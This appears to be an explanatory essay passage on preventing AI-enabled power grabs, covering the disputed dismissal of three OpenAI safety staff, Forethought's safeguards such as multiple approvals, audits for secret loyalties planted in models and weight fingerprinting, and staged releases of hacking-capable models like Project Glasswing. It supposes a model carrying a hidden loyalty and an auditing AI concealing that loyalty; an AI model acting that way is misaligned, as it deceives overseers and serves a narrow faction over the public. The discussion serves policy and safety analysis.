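Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the three employees who wrote the open letter. They and the company disagree about why. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

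OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not published the details. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News), and it denies abandoning its commitment to safety.

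The researchers describe their cases differently. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along.

Wang says the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she was given access to help with recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it and could not remove it herself. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed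 all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have reasons it can't reveal without exposing more sensitive information, and any company needs some rules about what its staff tell outsiders. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, whatever the company's motive was. Staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably have fewer of them. The three researchers fear this is already happening, though they don't say how many colleagues have become more cautious.

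They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also want it to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with such access could still report problems if the company had few employees left, but not if the company could end their access whenever it liked.

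All three dismissed staff in the dispute went on to tell the public what they thought was wrong, which a switched-off agent can't do.

### Replacing the checks that staff provide

One remedy is to require several people to approve important decisions. Forethought suggests this for any use of an AI model without its safety restrictions and for orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Bigger decisions would need more people to approve them. An army could instead put each small group of weapons under a different officer, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates.

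One objection to requiring several approvals is delay, which could be disastrous in a war. Leaders may also choose the people who approve their orders. Suppose an unlawful order needs three approvals and each person independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The order then has a 12.5 per cent chance of getting through. If the leader appoints three loyal people who each have only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, that chance rises to about 73 per cent.

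Developers could also train AI to put the law above the wishes of whoever operates it. This would protect people from a leader who gives openly illegal orders, but not from one who can change the law or influence the courts. Some dangerous orders are also legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI engineers follow every lawful instruction, including one to build a secret loyalty into the next model. The training may not last, because technical staff often retrain models during research and can accidentally weaken the rule.

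Auditors could look for such secret loyalties by studying the model, its training data and the code that trained it, while a separate team tried to plant a loyalty to see whether the safeguards stopped it. The developer could also calculate a digital fingerprint, a short string based on all the numbers that make up the model. Changing the model changes the fingerprint, so people who hold copies of the original fingerprint can detect tampering.

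But fingerprinting a model can't show that it was safe at the time. The leading developer may also know far more than its auditors about how to hide a loyalty in a model, and if the auditors use that developer's AI, the AI may hide the loyalty too. Forethought recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development, so that nobody can alter the whole process alone. It accepts that many such measures would slow the work, which gives companies a reason to drop them under pressure.

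### Spreading AI among several institutions

Governments could buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company's hidden loyalty would affect every system. If an army buys a third of its robots from each of three companies, a plot by one company could take control of only a third of them. But if all three companies build on the same AI model, whoever corrupted that model could control all the robots. Forethought therefore wants the suppliers to use models from different developers.

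Having several developers also creates risks, because they may cut corners on safety to get ahead of each other and they give attackers more targets. A single project could spend more on security and would have less reason to rush. Forethought acknowledges these advantages but still advises against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary.

Courts, legislatures and regulators might also need AI as good as the AI used by those they oversee. Suppose a government uses AI to write 1,000 pages of new rules overnight. At two minutes a page, a member of parliament would need more than 33 hours to read them, but could use an equally capable AI to find the changes that matter most. Forethought wants representatives of all the main parties to have access to AI that is good at strategy, so that it isn't available to only one side.

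Better AI would not give these institutions the legal power to demand documents or stop a project, and they might have to buy it from the companies they are supposed to oversee. Sharp and colleagues warn that regulators can also end up serving the industry they regulate.

Sharp and colleagues also discuss universal basic agency, the idea of giving everyone an AI agent. Each person would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people had better ones or could run more. A government could provide the agents itself or help people pay for private ones.

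Relying on one provider might make it hard for people to switch and could reduce competition. Timing is also difficult, because a government that acts now has to guess what people will need, but if it waits, a few companies may already dominate the market. People with little money would probably depend on their agents most, so failures and interruptions would hurt them most.

Online platforms could also make the agents much less useful by blocking them. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent to use it for them. Platforms would be allowed to restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, and would have to disclose how they treat agents.

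Basic agents would do more to increase people's power to act, such as by helping them appeal a fine, than to improve oversight. They can't reveal what a company is doing with a model it hasn't released.

### Who should have the most dangerous abilities?

Wider access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it also gives more people the means to cause serious harm. Restricting access has the opposite effects.

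Suppose one person in 100,000 would use an AI that is very good at hacking to do serious damage. If 100 million people can use it, about 1,000 of them are dangerous. If only 10,000 people can use it, there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that the group includes a dangerous person. Vetting could lower the chance further, but if someone in the group does attack, almost nobody outside it will have an equally good AI to defend themselves with.

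The best balance depends on what the AI can do. Forethought recommends different rules for four kinds of ability.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public, and otherwise several independent groups |

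For hacking, it makes sense to give defenders access first because they can use the AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get a similar model. These fixes last, so a short period of restricted access can make wider access safer later. But someone with early access could exploit a flaw instead of reporting it, so Forethought wants several parties to monitor even defensive use.

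### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, so it gave access only to selected organisations, not the public, so they could secure their software. The programme was called Project Glasswing. When Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, it found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but less clear evidence that the model was much better at finding them.

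The most restricted period ended on 9 June, about two months after Glasswing began, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public still did not get everything the selected organisations had. A company can enforce such limits while the model runs on computers it controls, but users can remove the safeguards from their own copies of an open-weight model.

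Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher if the list was out of date, but a large backlog probably remained.

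Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google released the model first to a select group of security specialists through its Fairwind Program. They got a version without the usual restrictions on hacking, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026).

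In both programmes the company chose who counted as trustworthy, which is a form of power. Organisations it left out had to wait for the tools while others secured their systems. But if the company had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have used it immediately, and the slow pace of repairs suggests many flaws would still have been unrepaired.

Defenders' head start is also temporary. Open-weight models have been six to seven months behind the best models at hacking. Given the same lag, the advantage Glasswing's participants gained in April could have disappeared by about November, with thousands of the flaws on Anthropic's list still not marked as fixed.
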